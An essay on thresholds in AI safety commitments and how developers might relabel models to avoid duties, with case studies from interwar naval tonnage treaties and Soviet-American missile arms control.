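# Thresholds in AI governance commitments and how they are relabelled

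## What thresholds do and how they can be met on paper

In AI governance, a threshold is the point at which a model, product or use enters a category and a duty begins to apply to it. The category may be "dangerous capability", "high-risk use", "deployment" or "frontier model", a term for the most capable models at a given time that each law and policy defines differently. Governments write thresholds into statutes, and AI developers write them into safety frameworks, the published policies that state which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Drafters set each threshold with some hazard in mind, such as the possibility that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

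A party can stay clear of a threshold while remaining close to the hazard it is meant to limit. Relabelling is a change in how someone classifies, measures or names something, where the change removes or avoids a duty without a matching fall in the hazard. The party then achieves formal compliance, which means it has met the wording of the commitment, whether or not it has served the purpose. Diplomats encountered this problem with warships, missiles and toxic chemicals decades before any company had an AI policy.

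Drafters accept the gap because the alternative is usually worse. If a company's duty is to take as much care as the danger deserves, nobody knows in advance what to build or buy, and two honest people can disagree afterwards about whether the company took enough care. With a threshold, the company knows what triggers the duty and can prepare for it, and an outsider can check one fact instead of judging a whole course of conduct. To make checking easy, drafters often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the hazard. For example, a ship's tonnage stands in for its fighting power, and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) stands in for what the model can do.

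### The if-then form

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the usual form of these commitments, which he helped develop in 2023. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In his extended example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot store the model this securely should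 neither deploy nor keep it.

Karnofsky favors the form partly because people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can agree to the same commitment, since it requires little of the doubters beyond running tests. The form also gives people who design capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) a definite question to answer. A company that expects the capability in a given year can work back from that date and hire its security staff in time.

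The common reference point for company frameworks is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments held in the policy archive AGORA. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. In it the company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds. In addition, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's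 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

By December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The policies shared a common form but worded their thresholds differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" level applied to models that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold at the time was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's was additional expected harm "at severe scale" over a baseline without generative AI. Meta considered how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so help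 that an attacker could find elsewhere may not have counted. A model could plausibly meet one of these thresholds and not another. The wording now also has legal weight, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds.

### A simple model and six routes

Most commitments of this kind reduce to a short formula. Let x be the object in question, say an AI model. The duty applies to x only if

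S(x) and E(x) and m(x) ≥ t and C(x)

Here S(x) is true when x is in scope, and E(x) is true when the triggering event has occurred. The measure is m(x), the line is t, and C(x) stands for any further condition in the rule. The hazard, h(x), is a separate quantity that is not in the formula. The drafters hope the four clauses will pick out the objects whose hazard exceeds some level h* that they want to guard against.

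Because "and" joins the clauses, the duty lapses as soon as one of them fails, so a party that wants to avoid it only has to make the easiest one fail. Each qualification added to spare harmless cases is therefore another possible way to avoid the duty. The formula also tracks the hazard only as well as m does. If m measured h perfectly, nobody could get under t without making the object safer.

Real measures fall far short of that. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment starts with an ideal experiment that nobody can run, in which novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help and a control group tries without it. The next best test is a laboratory task with a harmless stand-in, followed by tests built from transcripts of human experts advising novices. Simple question sets come last, and were the most common kind of evaluation when he wrote. Each step down takes fewer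 resources and gives less evidence about h.

A party can get around a duty in six ways: it can change the object, any one of the four clauses, or the rule as a whole.

- Design: the party replaces x with a version that falls just below t and carries about the same hazard.
- Scope: the party says that x lies outside the class of things the rule covers.
- Event: the party says that the triggering event has not happened.
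- Measure: the party chooses or tunes the test so that x scores below t.
- Condition: the party reads in an extra requirement, which x does not meet.
- Revision: the party changes the rule, by raising t, deleting a clause or weakening the duty itself.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised that if a frontier model scores 60 or more out of 100 on a laboratory biology test, outside specialists will get eight weeks to attack its safeguards before public release. The developer's new model scores 64. To estimate the hazard directly, researchers run a trial in which two groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous procedure. In the group using textbooks and a search engine, 10 succeed, compared with 30 in the group using the model. The hazard, measured as the difference between the groups, is 20 percentage points, and the drafters meant the commitment to cover any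 model above 10.

| Route | What the developer does | Score on record | Line | Duty applies? | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts that the promise covers the model | 64 | 60 | Yes | 20 |
| Design | Trains out textbook facts that the test rewards and any novice can look up | 59 | 60 | No | 20 |
| Scope | Points to a rival's stronger model and says its own is no longer "frontier" | 64 | 60 | No | 20 |
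| Event | Opens the model to 400,000 subscribers as a "beta" and says public release will come later | 64 | 60 | No | 20 |
| Measure | Allows one try per question and no search tool, where the 64 came from ten tries with search | 51 | 60 | No | 20 |
| Condition | Reads the promise as covering only models that can also run laboratory equipment unaided | 64 | 60 | No | 20 |
| Revision | Issues a new version of the promise, a week before release, with the line at 70 | 64 | 70 | No | 20 |

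The constant 20 is an assumption. In practice, most of these moves would lower the hazard a little. A beta reaches fewer people than a full release, and a trimmed model may be slightly less useful to a novice. The important question is whether the reduction is anywhere near proportionate to the duty removed. The routes also differ in what an outsider can see. Scope, event, condition and revision leave the 64 on the record, so a critic can at least object. After a change of design or measure, the record shows only a number below the threshold, and a critic would have to repeat the test or run the novice trial to find anything wrong.

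The Seoul text allows all six. It covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model might drop out of scope because a competitor has released a better one. The text does not define "deploy", and a May 2024 forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, regretted that the commitments contained nothing on internal deployment, where a developer uses a model for its own AI research. Companies choose their own thresholds and tests, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". For a model just below a threshold, the text requires little more than monitoring. The words "unless adequately mitigated" make a threshold depend partly on a company's opinion of its own safeguards. Companies' approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons.

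The signatories could reasonably defend this looseness on the grounds that the science was immature. A year later, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, still described setting and testing such thresholds as challenging. A rigid threshold set in May 2024 would probably have been in the wrong place. The text they signed does include one stricter demand, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

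### Telling relabelling from its neighbours

Open breach is the easiest to distinguish from relabelling. In an open breach, a party has a duty by its own assessment and does not perform it. For example, the developer records a 64, releases the model and skips the outside testing. The evidence is in the company's files, and nobody disputes what the terms mean.

Real risk reduction is harder to recognise because it can leave the same paper trail. Suppose the developer had trained out the troubleshooting advice that gets novices past the hard steps. The score might fall to the same 59, but a repeat of the trial would show perhaps 13 successes instead of 30, a hazard of 3 points. Only a measure of the hazard other than the one in the rule can distinguish this from the design route. The law review article *Good Faith and Law Evasion* applies the same test to legal rules generally. Switching from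 a forbidden activity to a new one is sometimes deterrence, but the law has failed if the new activity goes against its purpose as much as the old one did.

Honest correction of a bad threshold is even harder to distinguish from relabelling, because it also removes the duty without changing the hazard. In an honest correction, however, the hazard was below h* all along. If trials with several models scoring between 60 and 69 had found an uplift of only one or two points, 70 would be a better threshold. Tests can err in both directions. As Karnofsky notes in the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model can look weak because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and it can look strong because it has memorised similar tasks. He suggests guarding against the first error with a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests show that the model is near the tripwire. A party that removes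 a buffer may be correcting excessive caution or removing the margin that protected against a bad test.

An honest correction to a threshold should come with data that others can examine and a reason that applies to more models than the one awaiting release. It counts in a company's favour if it has also lowered thresholds when the evidence supported doing so. It counts against a company if it scrutinises results unevenly, for example by rerunning a test with fresh questions after a score of 64 when it would have accepted a 56 without rechecking. Timing is weaker evidence of relabelling than critics tend to assume, because a company has most reason to examine a threshold closely when a model is about to reach it. Relabelling in this sense does not require a bad motive, so outsiders do not have to establish one, which they can seldom do.

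Actual conduct can be hard to classify. The Seoul signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what they produced, recorded in early 2025 that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing such a framework, and that Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. On that description, IBM appears simply not to have done what it promised. Samsung did publish something called a safety framework, but whether it meets the commitment depends on how much of it concerns severe risk.

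### Creative compliance

Sociologists of law have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in tax and accounting. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called it "creative compliance" in a 1991 article, *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some pay and grumble, and some cheat. Others, who have the resources, get lawyers to change the legal form of their affairs so they can claim the rule doesn't apply to them. This last response is creative compliance, which satisfies the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it.

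Her best example has the same structure as the formula. British company law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So A would take exactly half of the shares, let its bank hold the other half, and have each side appoint half of the directors. But A's directors had two votes each, while the bank's had one. A therefore controlled every decision, but B fell outside both definitions, so its debts stayed out of A's published accounts. In another of her cases, employers stayed outside the scope of a rule. They had been paying bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions, and when the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, they switched to paying in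 fine wine.

The practice can do large-scale damage. In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, McBarnet (2010) drew on some 25 years of interviews with bankers, lawyers, accountants and regulators. She argued that a crucial driver of much of the structured finance that failed in the banking crisis was the wish to get around rules on how much capital banks must hold. Banks moved assets into separate legal entities, which took the risk off the regulated balance sheet but left it in the financial system. Defenders of such structures say they have real commercial uses, and McBarnet concedes that nobody can say whether a given device is "perfectly legal" until a court has ruled.

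Her material applies to AI commitments with one large adjustment. A taxpayer has to hire people to find gaps in a text that a legislature wrote. A developer with a voluntary framework writes the text, interprets it and can amend it, and also runs the test, usually with no court to rule that it has gone too far. Revising the text, which takes a taxpayer years of lobbying, may be the developer's easiest option.

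### What a good compliance record shows

Scholars of international relations have argued over the related question of why states seem to keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, takes this record largely at face value and argues that states generally mean to comply. It traces most failures to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity to carry out the duties, and the time that social and economic change takes. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, technical assistance, and talks to settle disputes over meaning.

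George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that the compliance record shows little without a measure of depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They argued that states comply so well because they often sign shallow agreements, and that deep agreements create a temptation to cheat and need enforcement to survive. In the formula, a commitment is shallow if t is above anything anyone plans to build, or if the duty matches existing practice. Every party then complies fully without changing what it does.

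A simple count of violations misses relabelling. Búzás (2017), in *Evading international law*, calls evasion a "false positive" because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation. In one of his cases, British immigration officers posted to Prague airport in 2001 turned back likely asylum seekers before they boarded. The Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their country of nationality, so it did not cover these people, who had not left theirs. Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, extends the argument to racial equality. He argues that treaties capture social norms imperfectly and that abuses persist in the gaps even when states technically comply.

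The three accounts predict different patterns of conduct. If Chayes and Chayes are right about a given commitment, mistakes should fall on both sides of the line, with some parties applying the duty where they need not, and clarification should reduce these mistakes. If the commitment is shallow, conduct should be much the same before and after signature. If parties are relabelling, their conduct changes, but objects cluster just under t, and parties dispute definitions when the duty becomes burdensome. The remedies also differ. Enforcement requires a breach to punish, and relabelling involves no obvious breach. Clearer wording can make matters worse, because creative compliance relies on precise definitions, though broad definitions also cause problems.

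Even the rate of compliance with AI safety frameworks is hard to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%.

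## Warship tonnage limits between the world wars

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s left a fuller record of compliance than AI safety frameworks have so far. A warship's weight can be measured, the treaties stated their limits to the ton, and historians can now compare the weights governments declared with those of the ships they built.

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington in February 1922 to end a race to build battleships. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (Foreign Office, 1924) limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The limits on replacement tonnage were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A new capital ship could displace no more than 35,000 tons, and with few exceptions the signatories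 could not start building one for ten years.

### What the definitions covered

The treaty defined a capital ship as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that had a standard displacement above 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. An aircraft carrier was a warship above 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". Standard displacement was the weight of the ship ready for sea, including her crew, guns, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but not fuel or reserve water for the boilers. This suited navies that had to cross oceans, because they could carry more fuel without exceeding the limit. Governments reported the displacement and main dimensions of new capital ships and carriers to one another, but nobody had a right to inspect the ships.

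Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry a gun above 8 inches. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that within those limits a government could have as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could afford. The treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers, so a government could also build any number of smaller ones.

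The conference set no limit on the number of cruisers, mainly because Britain's delegates believed they needed 70 to police the empire, far more than the Americans or the Japanese wanted. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute grew so heated that the conference gave up on setting a total. It based the size limit on Britain's Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns, so the limit was slightly above the most powerful modern cruisers afloat.

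### Building up to the limit

Most cruisers of the First World War were much smaller than 10,000 tons, with guns of about 6 inches. After 1922, according to publisher Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London* (2020), navies competed to build "treaty cruisers" of the full 10,000 tons with several 8-inch guns, as well as submarines. The American Pensacola class, in service from 1929, carried ten 8-inch guns on 9,100 tons. Japan's Myōkō class, in service from 1928, also carried ten. Japan declared those ships at 10,000 tons, but reference works put them as high as 11,600.

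Apart from the Japanese understatement, none of this broke or evaded the treaty. The delegates had knowingly left cruiser numbers open, and a 9,100-ton cruiser complied on any reading. But when a treaty limits the size of each ship and not the total tonnage, every navy has a reason to build each ship as large as the limit allows. In March 1931 London's *Daily Telegraph*, as relayed in the United Press Association report *Royal Navy Cruisers*, called the type a hybrid "born of political expediency" and compared the ships to Britain's early battlecruisers, three of which had blown up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. This was one newspaper's account of what admirals thought, but it suggests that the 10,000-ton ceiling was influencing designs more than the navy's needs were.

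### The carrier Ryūjō

Japan's carrier Ryūjō was the plainest case of designing a ship to fall just under a limit, as manufacturers have since done with computer chips. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the first plan was for an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, too small to count towards the 81,000 tons of carriers that Japan was allowed. The navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be effective. Its designers added a second hangar above the first, so that she could carry 48 aircraft and operate 37 of them, but kept the hull the same size. She entered service in May 1933 dangerously top-heavy, and about a year later she returned to the dockyard to be made more stable.

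References disagree about the ship's displacement. Navypedia, an online encyclopedia of warships, puts her actual displacement near 10,000 tons, against the 8,000 declared. Other references give 8,000 tons as her standard displacement when new and about 10,000 for a heavier loading condition, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different measures. By 1936, after two rebuilds, her standard displacement was about 10,400 tons, which would have made her a carrier even under the 1922 definition.

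### The repairs of 1930

The five powers met again in London and signed a second treaty in April 1930, while Ryūjō was still under construction. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (available from NavWeaps) has a definition of a carrier that covers any surface warship designed exclusively for aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Ryūjō therefore counted as a carrier after all, and Japan completed no more ships of her type.

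Cruisers now had tonnage limits too, although France and Italy did not accept them. The negotiators classed cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers totalling 180,000 tons, Britain and its dominions 15 totalling 146,800 tons, and Japan 12 totalling 108,400 tons. The limits for light cruisers were 143,500 tons for the United States, 192,200 for Britain and its dominions, and 100,450 for Japan. Destroyers and submarines also had tonnage limits, and governments had to report the displacement and largest gun of each new ship in these classes.

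The exemptions were also tighter. A surface warship between 600 and 2,000 tons stayed outside the totals only if it had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a designed speed of at most 20 knots. This meant a navy could not exclude a small destroyer by calling it an escort. In May and June 1930 the American government exchanged notes with Japan and Britain to confirm that "category", in the clause on replacing old ships, included the two sub-categories of cruiser, because a navy might otherwise have replaced an old light cruiser with a heavy one.

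Japan then designed ships to fit the new exemptions. Ships of 600 tons or less were exempt whatever their armament, and Japanese designers fitted much of a destroyer's weaponry into torpedo boats of about that size. One, the Tomozuru, capsized in March 1934. Support ships were exempt if they met a list of conditions, and in April 1933 Japan laid down the Taigei, a submarine tender that it could later convert and that became the carrier Ryūhō in 1942.

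### Mogami's guns

Japan tested the 6.1-inch gun limit that separated light cruisers from heavy ones with its four Mogami-class ships. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, Japan had used up its allowance for heavy cruisers by 1931 but could legally build another 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936. The naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, totalling 50,900 tons. It wanted fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, a speed of 37 knots, and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells, roughly the protection of the earlier heavy cruisers. It also required that dockyards be able to replace the triple turrets quickly with twin 8-inch turrets.

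All this would not fit into 8,500 tons. The 1931 design already came to 9,500 tons, even though the builders welded the hull to save weight. Mogami's hull deformed in light seas on her trials, and a typhoon later badly damaged her and her sister Mikuma. The navy strengthened all four ships, which brought the second pair to 11,200 tons. Declaring the lower figure also let Japan plan six cruisers within the 50,955 tons, when only five would have fitted at 9,500 tons each.

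In 1939 and 1940 the navy replaced each ship's fifteen 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, the last two of the six cruisers became the Tone class, which changed to 8-inch guns during construction, and the navy reused Mogami's old turrets, some of them on the Yamato-class battleships.

Japan broke no treaty by exchanging the guns, because the limits had expired at the end of 1936. But while the limits were in force, it had built ships that counted as light cruisers and needed only a refit to become heavy ones. The 1930 treaty classified a cruiser by the guns it carried and did not cover which guns its turret mountings could take. Other navies could at least see the fifteen guns, and the United States responded with its own fifteen-gun light cruisers, the Brooklyn class.

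Foreign navies had trouble working out the ships' true weight. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class*, an American recognition sheet from October 1942, lists 8,500 tons as "official" and 14,000 as "estimated". Navypedia lists 12,000 to 12,400 tons for the rearmed ships. The official figure was far too low, and the Americans, who had no inspections to rely on, had overcorrected.

### Germany's armoured ships and the declared figures

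Germany had a separate 10,000-ton limit. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 allowed it to replace its old battleships only with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, but the clause did not limit gun calibre. The Allies probably expected slow coastal vessels. German designers saved weight with diesel engines and welding, and gave the Deutschland, begun in 1929, six 11-inch guns. It could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun most battleships. Its guns would have made it a capital ship under the Washington definition, but that definition did not apply to Germany. The ship also exceeded the Versailles limit by about 600 tons on the usual figures, and its two later sister ships were heavier still.

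| Ship | Declared standard displacement (tons) | Figures in reference works (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Myōkō class, Japan | 10,000 | Up to 11,600 |
| Ryūjō, Japan | 8,000 | 8,000 or nearly 10,000 when new; 10,400 by 1936 |
| Mogami class, Japan | 8,500 | 9,500 in the 1931 design; 11,200 after strengthening; 12,000 to 12,400 with 8-inch guns |
| Deutschland, Germany | 10,000 | About 10,600 |

Some references use metric tons and others the treaty's ton of 2,240 pounds, but the two differ by less than 2%, so units explain little of the discrepancy. Honest error explains some of it, since ships often come out heavier than their designers intend. Error is a weak explanation for Mogami, whose design was already a thousand tons over before construction began. Understating a ship's weight is a concealed breach rather than relabelling. Ryūjō's first design and Mogami's replaceable turrets, by contrast,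 would have complied with the treaty's wording even if every declared figure had been accurate.

### Whether the limits reduced the danger

The treaties stopped the race in capital ships for more than a decade. The Washington tables list 45 completed American, British and Japanese capital ships for disposal, and 19 American and Japanese ships still under construction. Many of the completed ships were obsolete, but the unfinished ones would have been among the most powerful in the world. The London treaty required the disposal of nine more and extended the ban on new construction through 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents this record as an instructive example of mutual benefit. But some of the disposals were reversible. The London treaty let Japan keep the battleship Hiei for training, with some of its guns, armour and boilers removed, and Japan restored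 it to full fighting condition after the limits expired.

The treaty may not deserve all the credit. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that it followed the political direction already set in London, Washington and Tokyo. From 1919, for example, the British government told its armed forces to budget as though no great war would come for ten years. If he is right, the agreement was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

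The evidence only partly supports this. British leaders discussed a naval race with the United States as a real possibility and, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, thought entering one would be their biggest decision since 1914. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted limits on his own fleet because they would also reduce the American one. Neither government seems to have assumed that the Americans would stop building on their own. Governments had also gone well beyond making plans and had begun building the 19 unfinished ships.

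The cruiser race involved less tonnage than the battleship race it replaced. The eleven unfinished capital ships that the United States abandoned would have displaced more than 460,000 tons. The London treaty later allowed the three largest navies a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers. This comparison overstates the Washington treaty's effect if Congress would have cancelled some of the eleven ships anyway.

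*The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (Hone, 1979) describes the treaty's purpose as leaving each power enough ships to defend itself while making victory too uncertain for any of them to risk war. That balance lasted as long as the limits did. Japan attacked the United States almost five years after the limits expired, so the war is weak evidence against them. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (Libertarian Institute, 2025), an opinion piece, makes a similar case, citing John Jordan's history *Warships After Washington* as evidence that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five signatories fairly well.

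But tonnage proved a poor guide to which ships would matter most. The Washington treaty allowed each power to turn two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. Japan's Akagi and Kaga, both on the scrapping list, were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. During the Cold War, the political scientist Hedley Bull pointed out that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. He warned that something similar could happen if the United States and the Soviet Union limited only their intercontinental nuclear weapons.

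## Missile categories in Soviet, Russian and American treaties

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles, in May 1972, had the kind of gaps Bull feared, because they left out bombers, mobile launchers and the number of warheads on each missile. The two governments spent the next two decades closing some of these gaps and rewriting definitions, several of which had failed in a dispute over a single missile.

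### Heavy missiles without a definition

The 1972 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and is usually called SALT I. It stopped both sides from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range above 5,500 km. They could still put new missiles into old launchers, but could not convert a launcher for a "light" ICBM into one for a modern "heavy" ICBM. According to a narrative of the talks held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), this clause kept the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones such as the SS-9, then its largest and most powerful. (The SS numbers are American names for Soviet missiles.)

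The negotiators of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) never agreed on what "heavy" meant. In a statement on the day of signature, included in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the agreement, the American delegation regretted that the Soviet side would not accept a common definition. The United States would therefore treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". The largest light ICBM at the time was the Soviet SS-11.

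The delegations did agree on a limit for silos, which satellites could photograph. Neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, and both delegations understood this to allow increases of no more than 10 to 15 per cent. But a silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter. Increasing the depth by 15 per cent adds 15 per cent to the volume, increasing the diameter by the same proportion adds 32 per cent, and doing both adds 52 per cent.

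In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into rebuilt SS-11 silos. The dimensions below are approximate and come from reference works. The throw-weights (the payloads the missiles could deliver) are those the Soviet Union declared in 1991 for a later treaty, START I.

| | SS-11 | SS-19 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (m) | 19 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Diameter (m) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
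| Volume as a plain cylinder (m³) | 60 | 118 | 2.0 |
| Throw-weight (kg) | 1,200 | 4,350 | 3.6 |

On these figures the SS-19 was heavy by the American definition. But the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition, and a State Department review in 1978 did not call the missile a violation. The silo limit had not prevented it either, because a larger missile can use space that a smaller one leaves empty. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a Heritage Foundation survey from the same year, objected to this kind of reasoning and warned that legalistic defences could be self-defeating if they neglected the political context.

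Soviet negotiators had openly refused the definition, probably because their designers were already working on the SS-19, and the Americans signed anyway. The consequences became clear later in the decade, when throw-weight became the main American worry about Soviet forces. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes intelligence projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. It also notes that the United States still had more strategic warheads overall and forces better able to survive an attack.

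A submarine is an even clearer example of a country complying with a treaty without reducing the hazard. The Soviet Union took a Yankee-class submarine out of service as a ballistic missile carrier, as SALT I required. It then rebuilt and lengthened the submarine to carry long-range cruise missiles, which the agreement did not cover. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a secret directive that President Reagan issued in February 1985, judged that this was not a violation but that the converted submarine was a threat "similar to the original".

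### Weights and "new types" in SALT II

The definition of a heavy missile was still unsettled in late 1975, according to an American negotiating paper in the Ford Library. The two governments agreed on one in SALT II, which they signed in June 1979. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), an ICBM is heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM deployed at signature. The treaty documents on Law Insider identify that missile as the SS-19, so the missile that had made the definition necessary counted as light.

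The treaty also replaced the limit on silo dimensions with a single limit of 32 per cent on the increase in volume, which matches a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone. The baseline was the silo's size in May 1972 or when it became operational, whichever was later, so a party could not enlarge a silo in several small steps and measure each one from the new size.

Each side could test and deploy only one "new type" of ICBM, which had to be light. The United States had first proposed banning all new types, but the Soviet Union refused. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in the number of its stages or the propellant of any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Either side could modernise an existing missile within those limits.

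The negotiators also anticipated that a party might keep changing its one permitted new missile, so they limited later changes. After the twenty-fifth test launch, or the last before deployment if that came sooner, the missile could not vary by more than 5 per cent from its established dimensions and weights.

### The SS-25

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 missile in October 1982 and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it tested another, the SS-25, a small solid-fuel missile that carried a single warhead and could travel on a truck. Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. According to a State Department paper, the United States rejected this claim because the two missiles differed in throw-weight.

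The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. Moscow did not disclose either missile's specifications, so the Americans calculated them by observing test flights and intercepting telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to the ground.

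Suppose the American estimates put the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. If the true figures were 120 and 125, the difference would have been about 4 per cent, and the SS-25 would have been legal. Akhromeyev's argument therefore required the Americans to have underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25, each by about 20 per cent. That was possible, but in 1991 the Soviet Union declared 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25 under START I, a difference of 67 per cent. START I measured throw-weight under somewhat different rules, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it strongly favours the American side.

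The United States also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type. For an existing type with a single warhead, the treaty required the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries the warhead through the atmosphere, to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. Without this rule, a party could test a powerful missile with one light warhead and add more later. In his February directive, Reagan found that the SS-25 broke this rule too.

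Both governments stated their positions without qualification. In June 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass said that no second new type existed and that Washington was presenting the old SS-13 as a new missile, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. That autumn Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SS-25's deployment an "unquestionable violation", according to the same newspaper's *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Some outside analysts were less sure. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition imprecise and reported that some thought the missile might be allowed by a loophole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) said the Soviets were obviously exploiting ambiguities, and expected "a certain amount of chiseling" within the letter of such treaties. It estimated that the Soviets would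 gain a few years' head start on a mobile missile that many American defence experts would welcome, because mobile missiles are harder to destroy in a first strike.

The definition was reasonably clear about what throw-weight included and how much it could change. But the negotiators had not agreed on the SS-13's throw-weight, so each side measured the change from its own baseline.

The allegation of concealment concerned telemetry. SALT II prohibited encryption that impeded verification, but allowed it otherwise. American negotiators conceded at the time that deciding when encryption impeded verification would be a "judgment call". The Soviet Union sharply increased its encryption around 1981, and American officials said it was heaviest on the SS-25. A second White House directive, in December 1985, called this deliberate and also accused Moscow of hiding which launcher went with the missile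 during tests. Moscow said its encryption was within the rules. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the talks, thought the increase came when the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II.

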